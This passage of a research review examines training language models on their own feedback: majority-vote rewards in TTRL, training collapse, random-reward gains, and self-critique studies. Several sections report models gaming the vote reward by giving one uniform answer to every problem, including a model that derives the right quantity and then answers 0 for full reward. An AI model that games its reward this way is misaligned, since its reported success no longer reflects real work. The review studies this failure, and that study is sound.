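Real training runs finish both above and below this end point. On one competition set, a vote over 1,024 samples from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL, the average accuracy of a single sample was 68.1%. (He et al. label the set AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one Zuo et al. report for AMC, an easier competition.) In other runs, accuracy fell far below where it started.

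In both cases the majority answers must have changed on many problems, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. The theorem treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. What a model usefully learns on one problem can carry over to others, sometimes even when the vote was wrong, and so can a habit of always giving the same answer. Sharpening explains why a vote rarely corrects the answer to the problem it is applied to, but the collapse depends on what carries over between problems.

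In longer runs, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with eight samples per problem and tested it on AIME and AMC problems. At first, training with the majority vote as the reward worked as well as training with the real answers, and sometimes better. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch settings, KL penalty and number of samples, but even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

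Using more samples in each vote made the model collapse sooner. With 32 samples per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass. More samples give a more reliable estimate of the model's favorite answer, but He and colleagues think they also strengthen the push toward it. The earlier collapse is a problem for the view that feedback helps to the extent that its verdicts are right, at least if one measures the verdicts only at the start.

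He and colleagues say that training on intrinsic rewards will always collapse eventually, which slightly overstates their results. Training on self-certainty did not collapse in some of their settings, although it brought little improvement.

#### One problem at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. They used the trajectory-level reward, so the results are about confidence, not voting. After each pass, they checked the model's answer when it always chose the most probable next token.

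The model's default answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. On the two problems it corrected, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even though the default answer was initially wrong. Rewarding confidence can therefore correct an error only when the model is already more confident in the correct solution than its default answer suggests.

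#### Small sets and large sets

Whether training collapses also depends on the number of different problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, with every run lasting 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

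Too much repetition cannot be the cause, because over 600 steps the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and each problem in the largest set only about once. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* offers a plausible explanation. On a small set, the model's samples soon agree on every problem, and training effectively stops. On a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its samples disagree, so training continues to push it toward agreement, which it can easily reach by giving the same answer to every problem.

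He et al. instead suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was just 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that stops receiving updates also stops changing. Either would explain why TTRL works on a test of 30 problems when a similar reward fails on thousands.

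### Using collapse to compare models

Some models last much longer than others before they collapse. He and colleagues use this difference to predict which models will benefit from ordinary training with an answer key. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the vote and the answer key give the same reward. It can stay high when the majority answer is wrong, because the vote still gives zero to the other wrong answers. It falls below 1% only when nearly every sample is either a wrong answer that agrees with the majority or a correct answer that the vote rejects.

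Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from training with real answers. The step at which a model collapsed, called the Model Collapse Step, predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. The models took 14 to 195 steps to collapse under settings chosen to speed it up, and the whole comparison used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs.

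He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no answer key, but although the training needs none, reward accuracy as they define it compares the vote with the correct answers. A practitioner without labels would have to detect the collapse in some other way, such as from a sudden jump in agreement. Seven models are also too few to show that the relationship would hold for a new model family.

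### Attempts to prevent collapse

The easiest precaution is to stop training before accuracy falls. In the Self-Rewarded Training experiments, accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, and a labeled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find that step. Stopping there keeps the gains but does not make longer training possible, and finding the step requires some known correct answers.

Another option is to train on easier problems. The researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's samples agreed most, which can be identified without labels. The model did not collapse in three passes through this subset, or about 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step, roughly twice as long as accuracy took to peak on the full set. The subset had about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that caused a collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, so its size alone probably does not explain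 the difference.

A third fix is to stop the model being trained from voting on the labels. In one experiment, the original model voted once on every problem, and those labels stayed fixed. Giving a uniform answer then earned the model no extra reward, because its answers no longer changed the labels. Training was much more stable than ordinary Self-Rewarded Training, with similar accuracy. But training can still fail with fixed labels. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch of old samples, accuracy on three other tests fell to zero.

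Fixed labels also never improve. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to keep the stability while letting the labels improve. In one version, the teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model, does the voting. After each step, the teacher moves about 1% of the way toward the model in training at first, and much less later. Its labels became more accurate during training, while the accuracy of a frozen teacher's labels stayed about the same.

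Another version of Co-rewarding asks every question in two wordings. The majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases the original questions, so this version gets some outside help. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on three tests after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Training signal | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
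|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.2 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 | 9.2 |
| Two wordings | 75.9 | 73.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher | 91.9 | 77.8 | 14.3 |
| Real answers | 85.1 | 83.6 | 20.6 |

The version with two wordings stayed stable on the easier MATH training set but collapsed on DAPO. The collapse makes sense because a model that gives the same answer to every question also agrees with itself across wordings. The version with the slow teacher stayed stable on both sets, but its training curves cover only about 300 steps. Ordinary voting can last 1,000 steps with good settings, so these runs are too short to show whether the teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. A weaker incentive to collapse remains, because if the teacher ever starts giving the same answer to every question, the model will again get full reward for repeating it.

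Other researchers have changed what the reward measures. A vote treats all minority answers alike, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this discards information about how the answers are spread. CoVo, the method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), also uses the reasoning. At each step of a solution, it computes which of the sampled final answers the model now finds most likely. Consistency is the share of steps at which that is the solution's own answer. Volatility is the position of the last step at which it is a different answer, divided by the number of steps. If the model favors another answer at steps 0, 1 and 4 of a ten-step solution, counting from zero, the solution's consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4. Correct solutions tended to settle on their answer earlier than incorrect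 ones.

CoVo combines the two numbers for all $G$ solutions that share a final answer:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert.$$

The formula is meant to reward high consistency and low volatility, but it rewards only high consistency. If all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, the volatility cancels out, and the reward is just their average consistency. The formula instead penalizes differences in volatility between solutions with the same answer.

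CoVo does not close the main loophole either. If every sample ends in the same answer, consistency is perfect because there is no competing answer. A separate bonus for less predictable reasoning steps discourages uniform outputs, but the final scores do not show how well it works over a long training run. CoVo's scores are also close to TTRL's. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% with CoVo and 67.8% with TTRL.

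Some later methods try to detect a wrong vote before training reinforces it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that tracks, for each problem, how dominant the leading answer is and how often it has recently changed. This can flag an unstable vote, but it can't distinguish a wrong answer that leads steadily from the start from a correct one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a tool to verify answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote, but the feedback then no longer comes entirely from the model.

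## When wrong feedback still teaches

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with TTRL, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 problems, even though the reward on those problems initially favored a wrong answer. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, the model could never have done better than its original majority vote.

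"TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" explains that even when a label is wrong, most wrong answers don't match it and so correctly receive zero reward. On AIME 2024, the majority vote among the model's answers initially picked the right label for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

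Counting rewards this way ignores how much weight each one gets. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up a sixth of the samples. GRPO gives each of those samples a weight of about +2.24 and each of the others about −0.45, so the wrongly rewarded sixth carries as much total weight as all the rest, and the reward directly reinforces only the wrong answer.

### How a batch outvotes a wrong label

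Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the improvement comes from the other problems in the batch. GRPO computes a gradient for each problem, the change to the weights that would increase the reward on that problem most quickly. It then adds up the gradients from the whole batch and updates the weights once. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

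A wrong label barely affects its own problem. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems that had at least one correct sample. By a first-order estimate, the update based on majority-vote labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* treats the vote as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. That is true of the label on a single problem, but not necessarily of the update from a whole batch.

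The effect of wrong labels depends on their error coherence, which is the degree to which wrong labels on different problems push the model's weights in the same direction. Errors that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel, while those that share a direction accumulate just as the useful signal does.

Wilson and colleagues make this precise by comparing two updates computed from the same samples, $G_{\text{vote}}$ with majority-vote labels and $G_{\text{key}}$ with an answer key:

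$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the part of the answer-key update that the vote fails to deliver. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, the part of the vote's update at right angles to the answer-key update. Let $R$ be the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{key}}$. The cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, is

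$$\cos = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R^2}}.$$

For a batch of $B$ problems, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have wrong labels, the misdirection is

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the errors and of the answer-key gradients. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors on different problems share a direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the answer-key gradients. An alignment of zero means no shared direction.

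For example, suppose a batch of 256 problems has 30% wrong labels, an answer-key alignment of 0.022, errors as long as the answer-key gradients, and no shrinkage. If the errors are unrelated, $R^2$ is 0.3/6.61, or about 0.045, and the cosine is about 0.98. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, $R^2$ is about 0.20 and the cosine falls to about 0.91. A batch ten times larger would raise the cosine to 0.997 for unrelated errors, but only to 0.92 for aligned errors.

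Shrinkage alone does not change the update's direction, but it increases the effect of any misdirection. In the example with shared errors, a shrinkage of one half would lower the cosine from 0.91 to about 0.75. If every label were wrong, low error coherence would not guarantee that any of the useful update survived.

### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

To test this account, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every solution they sampled from five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This let them calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same samples.

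Even two answer-key updates differ when they come from different problems, with a cosine of 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. A vote update and an answer-key update from different problems usually had about the same cosine, though it was lower for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 0.40 against 0.44. After a correction for the noise from sampling problems, the estimated cosine between vote and answer-key updates was 0.997 to 1.013 (sampling error can push estimates above 1), and every 95% interval included 1. The vote's errors had about as little in common with one another as the gradients from a random reward.

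The comparison leaves out problems on which all samples were correct or all were wrong, because an answer key produces no update on them. This excluded 92 of the 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, although the vote can still produce an update on many of them. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. These figures imply a cosine of about 0.89 for the whole batch, compared with 0.93 without those 92 problems.

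The clearest evidence comes from deliberately flipping correct rewards. The researchers flipped the same share of rewards in two ways, either at random or by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine similarity between each version's update and the answer-key update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
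|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A reward that was wrong at random 30% of the time gave a better update direction than one that was wrong 10% of the time according to a rule. This suggests that the usefulness of feedback depends on more than how often it is right. Randomly flipping 30% of the verdicts shrinks the expected update to 40% of its original size, but it still points in the right direction.

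However, error coherence alone does not determine whether wrong feedback still teaches. A separate reward model had an error alignment of 0.054, higher than the length rule's, but its noise-corrected cosine was 0.98. The size and direction of the shared error also matter. At a 30% flip rate, the length rule's cosine was negative. Misdirection alone cannot cause that, so the rule must have reversed the useful part of the update.

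Rewarding self-certainty gave less consistent results across models than voting did. After controlling for response length, its cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

### Where the match with an answer key ends

Updates can agree at each step without producing equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, using the vote as feedback in one run and an answer key in the other. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500, which was not used for training, had risen by 23.7 points in the vote run and 26.2 points in the key run. But accuracy when voting over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% in the vote run and to 84.5% in the key run.

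Of the 66 hardest-level problems that the original model's majority vote got wrong, 13 (about 20%) had a correct majority after training with the vote. Sampling again from the original model corrected only 7%. These problems were almost entirely absent from training, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

Still, a gain of 2.5 points is far smaller than TTRL's 18.8, though the two are not directly comparable because TTRL trained on the test problems themselves. Wilson and colleagues have shown that transfer between problems can raise a majority vote, but not that it explains all of TTRL's gain.

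The slow buildup of errors may be one reason for the gap with answer-key training. Across nine steps, the vote's errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though much more slowly than the useful signal. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly close the gap. The runs lasted only 26 steps, too short to show what happens in the long runs that end in collapse.

Old labels also helped less than new ones. At step 20, the original model's majority answers were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the answer-key update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Freezing the labels can make training more stable but may make each step less useful.

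Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, also attribute learning from wrong labels to shared weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the labels wrong. At first, the model's majority answers improved about equally on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems, but later the incorrectly labeled ones fell behind. They prove that correct labels can improve the model's answers to mislabeled problems as long as the share of wrong labels stays below a threshold. The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. A wrong majority label is usually the model's most likely answer, so the theorem explains learning from a mislabeled data set better than learning from majority-vote labels.

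### Why Qwen learned and Llama did not

Whether a model improves despite wrong labels can depend as much on the model as on the labels. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and algorithmic graph puzzles. For some problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the kind of mistake a majority vote makes. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama's results in those subjects and Qwen's results on graph puzzles got worse once half the labels were wrong.

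In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it was fitting wrong answers about as readily as right ones. It also learned small training sets quickly, but little of what it learned carried over to other problems. Given eight math problems with correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come close to its maximum and gained 29.7 points.

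The Qwen2.5-3B model that collapsed while training on science questions with majority-vote rewards had learned to answer 0 to all of them. At step 846, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 after deriving the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, and both responses earned the full reward.

Rahman and colleagues think the best predictor of success is faithfulness, meaning whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. In mathematics, Llama's samples were more varied than Qwen's, but its correct answers more often came with reasoning that did not justify them. The evidence is weaker in the other subjects. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers had supporting reasoning, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates. The researchers could distinguish the more successful models there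 only by counting how many different faithful approaches each used. They also relied on OpenAI's o3 model to judge faithfulness, on eight problems at a time.

Researchers got stronger evidence by changing a model's training directly. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 math problems with full reasoning and verified answers. The model could then learn from majority votes, from labels that were 70% wrong, and from only eight problems. When they removed the reasoning from the fine-tuning problems, the preparation did not help the model learn from votes or from eight problems, even with the extra mathematical text. Fine-tuning with the reasoning but without the extra text gave modest gains in those two settings. The preparation mattered, but it changed more than faithfulness, and it supplied verified answers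 from outside before the model began learning from its own feedback.

### Gains from random rewards

A model that improves after training with votes has not necessarily learned anything from them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from rewards that helped Qwen.

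The researchers attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 100%, so only the lower limit restricts it. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens even more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO raised the probability of whichever option the model was already more likely to choose.

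One such preference in Qwen2.5-Math models was writing solutions as computer code without running it, which was associated with better answers. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of responses that did this from 65% to over 90%. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients at a point where clipping has no effect, so their results show that votes carry information that random rewards lack. However, they trained only a Qwen model and did not include a random-reward control, which the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends.

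Some of the reported gains may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. They put the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500, compared with the 49% Shao and colleagues reported. Against that baseline, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points instead of 21. But a better evaluation might also have raised the score after training, and Chandak and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the trained models.

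The same criticism applies to the TTRL puzzle. The model started at 66.4% with a vote over 64 samples, which is surprisingly low if a single answer from the same model scores about 64% under standard conditions. This is another sign that TTRL's gains came partly from better formatting or fewer unfinished answers.

Shao and colleagues had also reported large gains from training on incorrect labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those labels and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on wrong labels scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded for using the right format. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training. Human mistakes also lowered accuracy,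 by 5 to 12%, in training on a set of database questions where 62% of the reference answers needed correction.

Two other explanations concern what the model already knows. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes some surprising results to test problems that leaked into a model's training data. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes that such results depend on how well the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k.

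### Shared errors and shared misconceptions

Wilson's and Rahman's groups mostly address different questions. Wilson and colleagues ask whether a vote pushes the model in the same direction as an answer key, while Rahman and colleagues ask whether a model learns something general when training pushes it. Both groups tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At the start of training, votes pushed this model in the same direction as an answer key, yet training it on math with votes made it worse.

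Repetition may explain part of the difference. In a standard run of 496 updates, Rahman and colleagues showed the model each of 1,024 problems about 31 times, so errors on the same problem could build up. Wilson and colleagues used less than a quarter of their 29,000 problems. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved despite the repetition, so the result must also depend on the model.

The gradient measurements suggest a possible reason. In a batch of eight problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for 30% of the change in Llama's output on that problem, but only 3% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A model that responds to each label as strongly as Llama does could memorize answers one by one, with or without reasoning to support them. Wilson and colleagues attribute Llama's figures partly to noise in small batches, and they did not test the Qwen2.5-Math models that Rahman and colleagues used, so this explanation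 is a guess.

The run that ended in 0 fits both accounts. Its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning, and its errors were no longer specific to each problem. A larger batch can't correct the error once the same wrong answer wins every vote.

The two accounts make different predictions when a model has a consistent misconception. Suppose it believes that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones and applies this belief to hundreds of physics questions. Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will do badly in such cases because the errors are all in the same direction. Measuring faithfulness would not reveal the problem, since Rahman and colleagues count reasoning as faithful if it supports the answer, even when the answer is wrong. So if faithful reasoning and plenty of relevant training are enough for voting to work, it should work here too. Neither group tested this.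 A direct test would use majority votes to train a model on two sets of problems with the same share of wrong majority answers. The mistakes would be unrelated in one set and come from a shared misconception in the other.

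## Asking a model to critique and correct itself

A model that criticizes and revises its draft can produce a correct answer that was missing from its samples, whereas voting and filtering can only choose among answers it has already written. But revision may also turn a correct draft into a wrong one.

### The break-even rule

Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first drafts, $b$ the share of right drafts that revision breaks, and $c$ the share of wrong drafts that it fixes. Accuracy after revision is

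$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)c.$$

Suppose revision breaks 5% of right answers and fixes 15% of wrong ones. A model that starts at 40% rises to 47%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 79%, because it has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Revision helps only if

$$p < \frac{c}{b+c},$$

which is 75% in this example. If the two rates stayed the same, each further round would close a fifth of the remaining distance to 75%, from above or below. In practice, $c$ probably falls from round to round, since the errors that survive tend to be the harder ones.

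Both rates depend on how well the model judges its drafts and on how well it rewrites them. Suppose the model rewrites only the drafts it rejects. With $t$ and $f$ again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts,

$$b = (1-t)\,h, \qquad c = (1-f)\,u,$$

where $h$ is the share of rejected right answers that the rewrite spoils and $u$ is the share of rejected wrong answers that it repairs. Perfect judgment brings $b$ down to zero, but $c$ can never exceed $u$. The generation-verification gap leaves out $u$ entirely, so a model with a wide gap may still be bad at revising. If the model rejects drafts at random and each rewrite is just a fresh attempt, accuracy stays the same on average.

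### The early dispute

In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 example critiques that each named a specific fault and a remedy, and let the models revise up to four times. The largest reported gain, 49.2 points for GPT-4 on dialogue, is less dramatic than it looks because it is the difference between two win rates. In head-to-head comparisons, the revised reply won 74.6% of the time and the first reply won 25.4%.

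The content of the critiques mattered much more for some tasks than for others. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic advice and 0 when it revised without any critique. When it tried to make code run faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same three conditions, so most of that score did not depend on the critique.

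In school mathematics, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about 25% of them were wrong. Even if every solution it criticized was wrong, it missed at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points.

Huang and colleagues then tested revision without outside help and found that scores mostly fell. On GSM8K, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. Llama-2 70B dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point, largely because it kept its first answer three quarters of the time. None of the three critique prompts they tried produced a gain, but the wording affected how far scores fell. Llama-2's score after one round ranged from 43.5% to 58.0%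 across the prompts.

The break-even rule explains why GPT-4 had little to gain. At 95.5% accuracy, changing 1% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels out correcting 21% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 was also tested on only 200 of the questions, so its first drop amounts to eight answers. High starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 started at 26% on HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts, and still gained nothing.

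Huang and colleagues offer another explanation. If the original prompt is good, the first answer is already the best the model can do, and asking it to look for problems mainly pushes it toward a different answer. This would be especially harmful on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options are often plausible.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Revision worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been fine-tuned on large amounts of data. The reviewers concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models choose among their own answers little better than chance, which supports this conclusion.

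### What newer models gain

The results for newer models are more favorable, at least on tasks with explicit rules to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. The tests included SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula; BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table converts their counts into the two rates from the break-even rule. For BIG-Bench, it covers only the questions without answer options, and for Humanity's Last Exam, only the multiple-choice questions.

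| Model | SAT: broken / fixed (%) | BIG-Bench: broken / fixed (%) | Last Exam: broken / fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6 / 50 | 24 / 15 | 63 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 74 | 24 / 14 | 77 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1 / 68 | 7 / 22 | 63 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 / 58 | 25 / 24 | 52 / 19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0 / 100 | 0 / 9 | 27 / 16 |

The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, 3 Pro Preview for SAT and BIG-Bench and 2.5 Pro for the exam.

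On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. Checking an answer only requires substituting the values into the formula, which these models could evidently do reliably.

Accuracy also rose for all five models on Humanity's Last Exam, but those gains mean much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 77% of its right answers wrong and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% because nearly nine in ten of its first answers were wrong. Picking a new answer at random from eight options would produce similar rates, 88% and 13%. Claude Haiku 4.5's gain was also not statistically significant. The gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were significant, although both models made more than half of their right answers wrong.

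Within BIG-Bench, revision helped more on tasks that two other language models rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). But a model that revises indiscriminately can make its answers worse. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues to target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with a single first answer, so the benefit may come from trying again rather than from the critique. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated these two effects by testing thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. It either tried again without a critique, received its own critique of the last attempt, or received a critique from another model acting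 as its teacher. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained between the first attempt and the tenth, with the best teacher chosen separately for each model.

| Task | Retry only | Own critiques | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

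Retrying without a critique produced 68% to 84% of the gain that models achieved with their own critiques. All the gains also depended on an external program that stopped the attempts at the first correct answer.

A model's own critiques helped most in programming and grid puzzles, where the critic received extra outside information. In programming it was given the results of running the code, and in grid puzzles a description of how the output differed from the correct grid. In mathematics, where it was given only the attempt, its critiques added 4 points. For language puzzles, the paper's text and table conflict on whether the model's own critiques improved final accuracy, but the difference is small either way.

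Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results makes the last column look somewhat better than it should. But its lead is too consistent to come from that alone, so critiques better than the models' own clearly exist.

### Finding the error and using the feedback

If a model's own critiques help so little, it may be failing to find its errors or failing to act on what it finds. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) largely removed the first problem by giving GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and having it explain each mistake without revealing the answer. Five models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4, had up to ten attempts with this feedback. This measures how well models use feedback, not self-improvement, because the feedback came from another model that had seen the answer.

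Good feedback helped considerably. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model leveled off below the accuracy the researchers estimated it would reach if it acted on all the sound feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25 points short of that estimate on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA.

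GPQA has four options per question, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would need at most four attempts. Some questions remained unsolved after ten because models kept returning to rejected options. Forcing the models to avoid earlier answers raised accuracy but still left some questions unsolved. Neither a model's initial confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained which questions it failed to solve.

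Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. But the model may often have been unable to use the feedback, since an accurate critique that leaves out the answer cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know. "Feedback resistance" still covered 72% of the trivia questions that Claude 3.7 failed to solve.

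The main obstacle seems to depend on the task. In one experiment with Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues showed the teacher the correct answer. Students' final accuracy on the language puzzles rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, so poor diagnosis had been limiting their improvement. On the grid puzzles, it rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%. An audit of the mathematics and language tasks found that at most 5% of the teachers' messages revealed the solution.

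Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the ability to use feedback is the central bottleneck. Across all pairs of models, the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. However, those gains include any improvement from simply retrying, so a student that benefits from ten attempts can appear to use feedback well even if it ignores every critique. Their finding that teaching and solving are different skills is more convincing. In 29% to 41% of the comparisons between two teachers, the weaker problem solver was the better teacher.

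In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tested how much the critique itself helps by always giving Qwen3-8B correct verdicts and varying only the accompanying text. On hard math problems, the model's own critiques raised accuracy by 5.2 points more than only telling it that the solution appeared to be wrong. A model can therefore write useful criticism of its own work, at least when something else determines which answers need it.

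### Training a checker with outside help

Wu and Raghunathan's main method teaches a model to find errors by first letting it see how the problem should be solved. Spotting a mistake is easier with a correct solution alongside, because the model only has to compare the two. The training works as follows:

1. Qwen3-8B attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the model starts to write a verdict and a critique of the attempt without seeing the reference solution.
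3. Another copy, which does see the reference, predicts how the same verdict and critique should continue at each token.
4. Training moves the predictions of the copy without the reference toward those of the copy with it.

A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. Once trained, the checker accepts or rejects each attempt without a reference solution, and the generator rewrites rejected attempts for up to 20 rounds.

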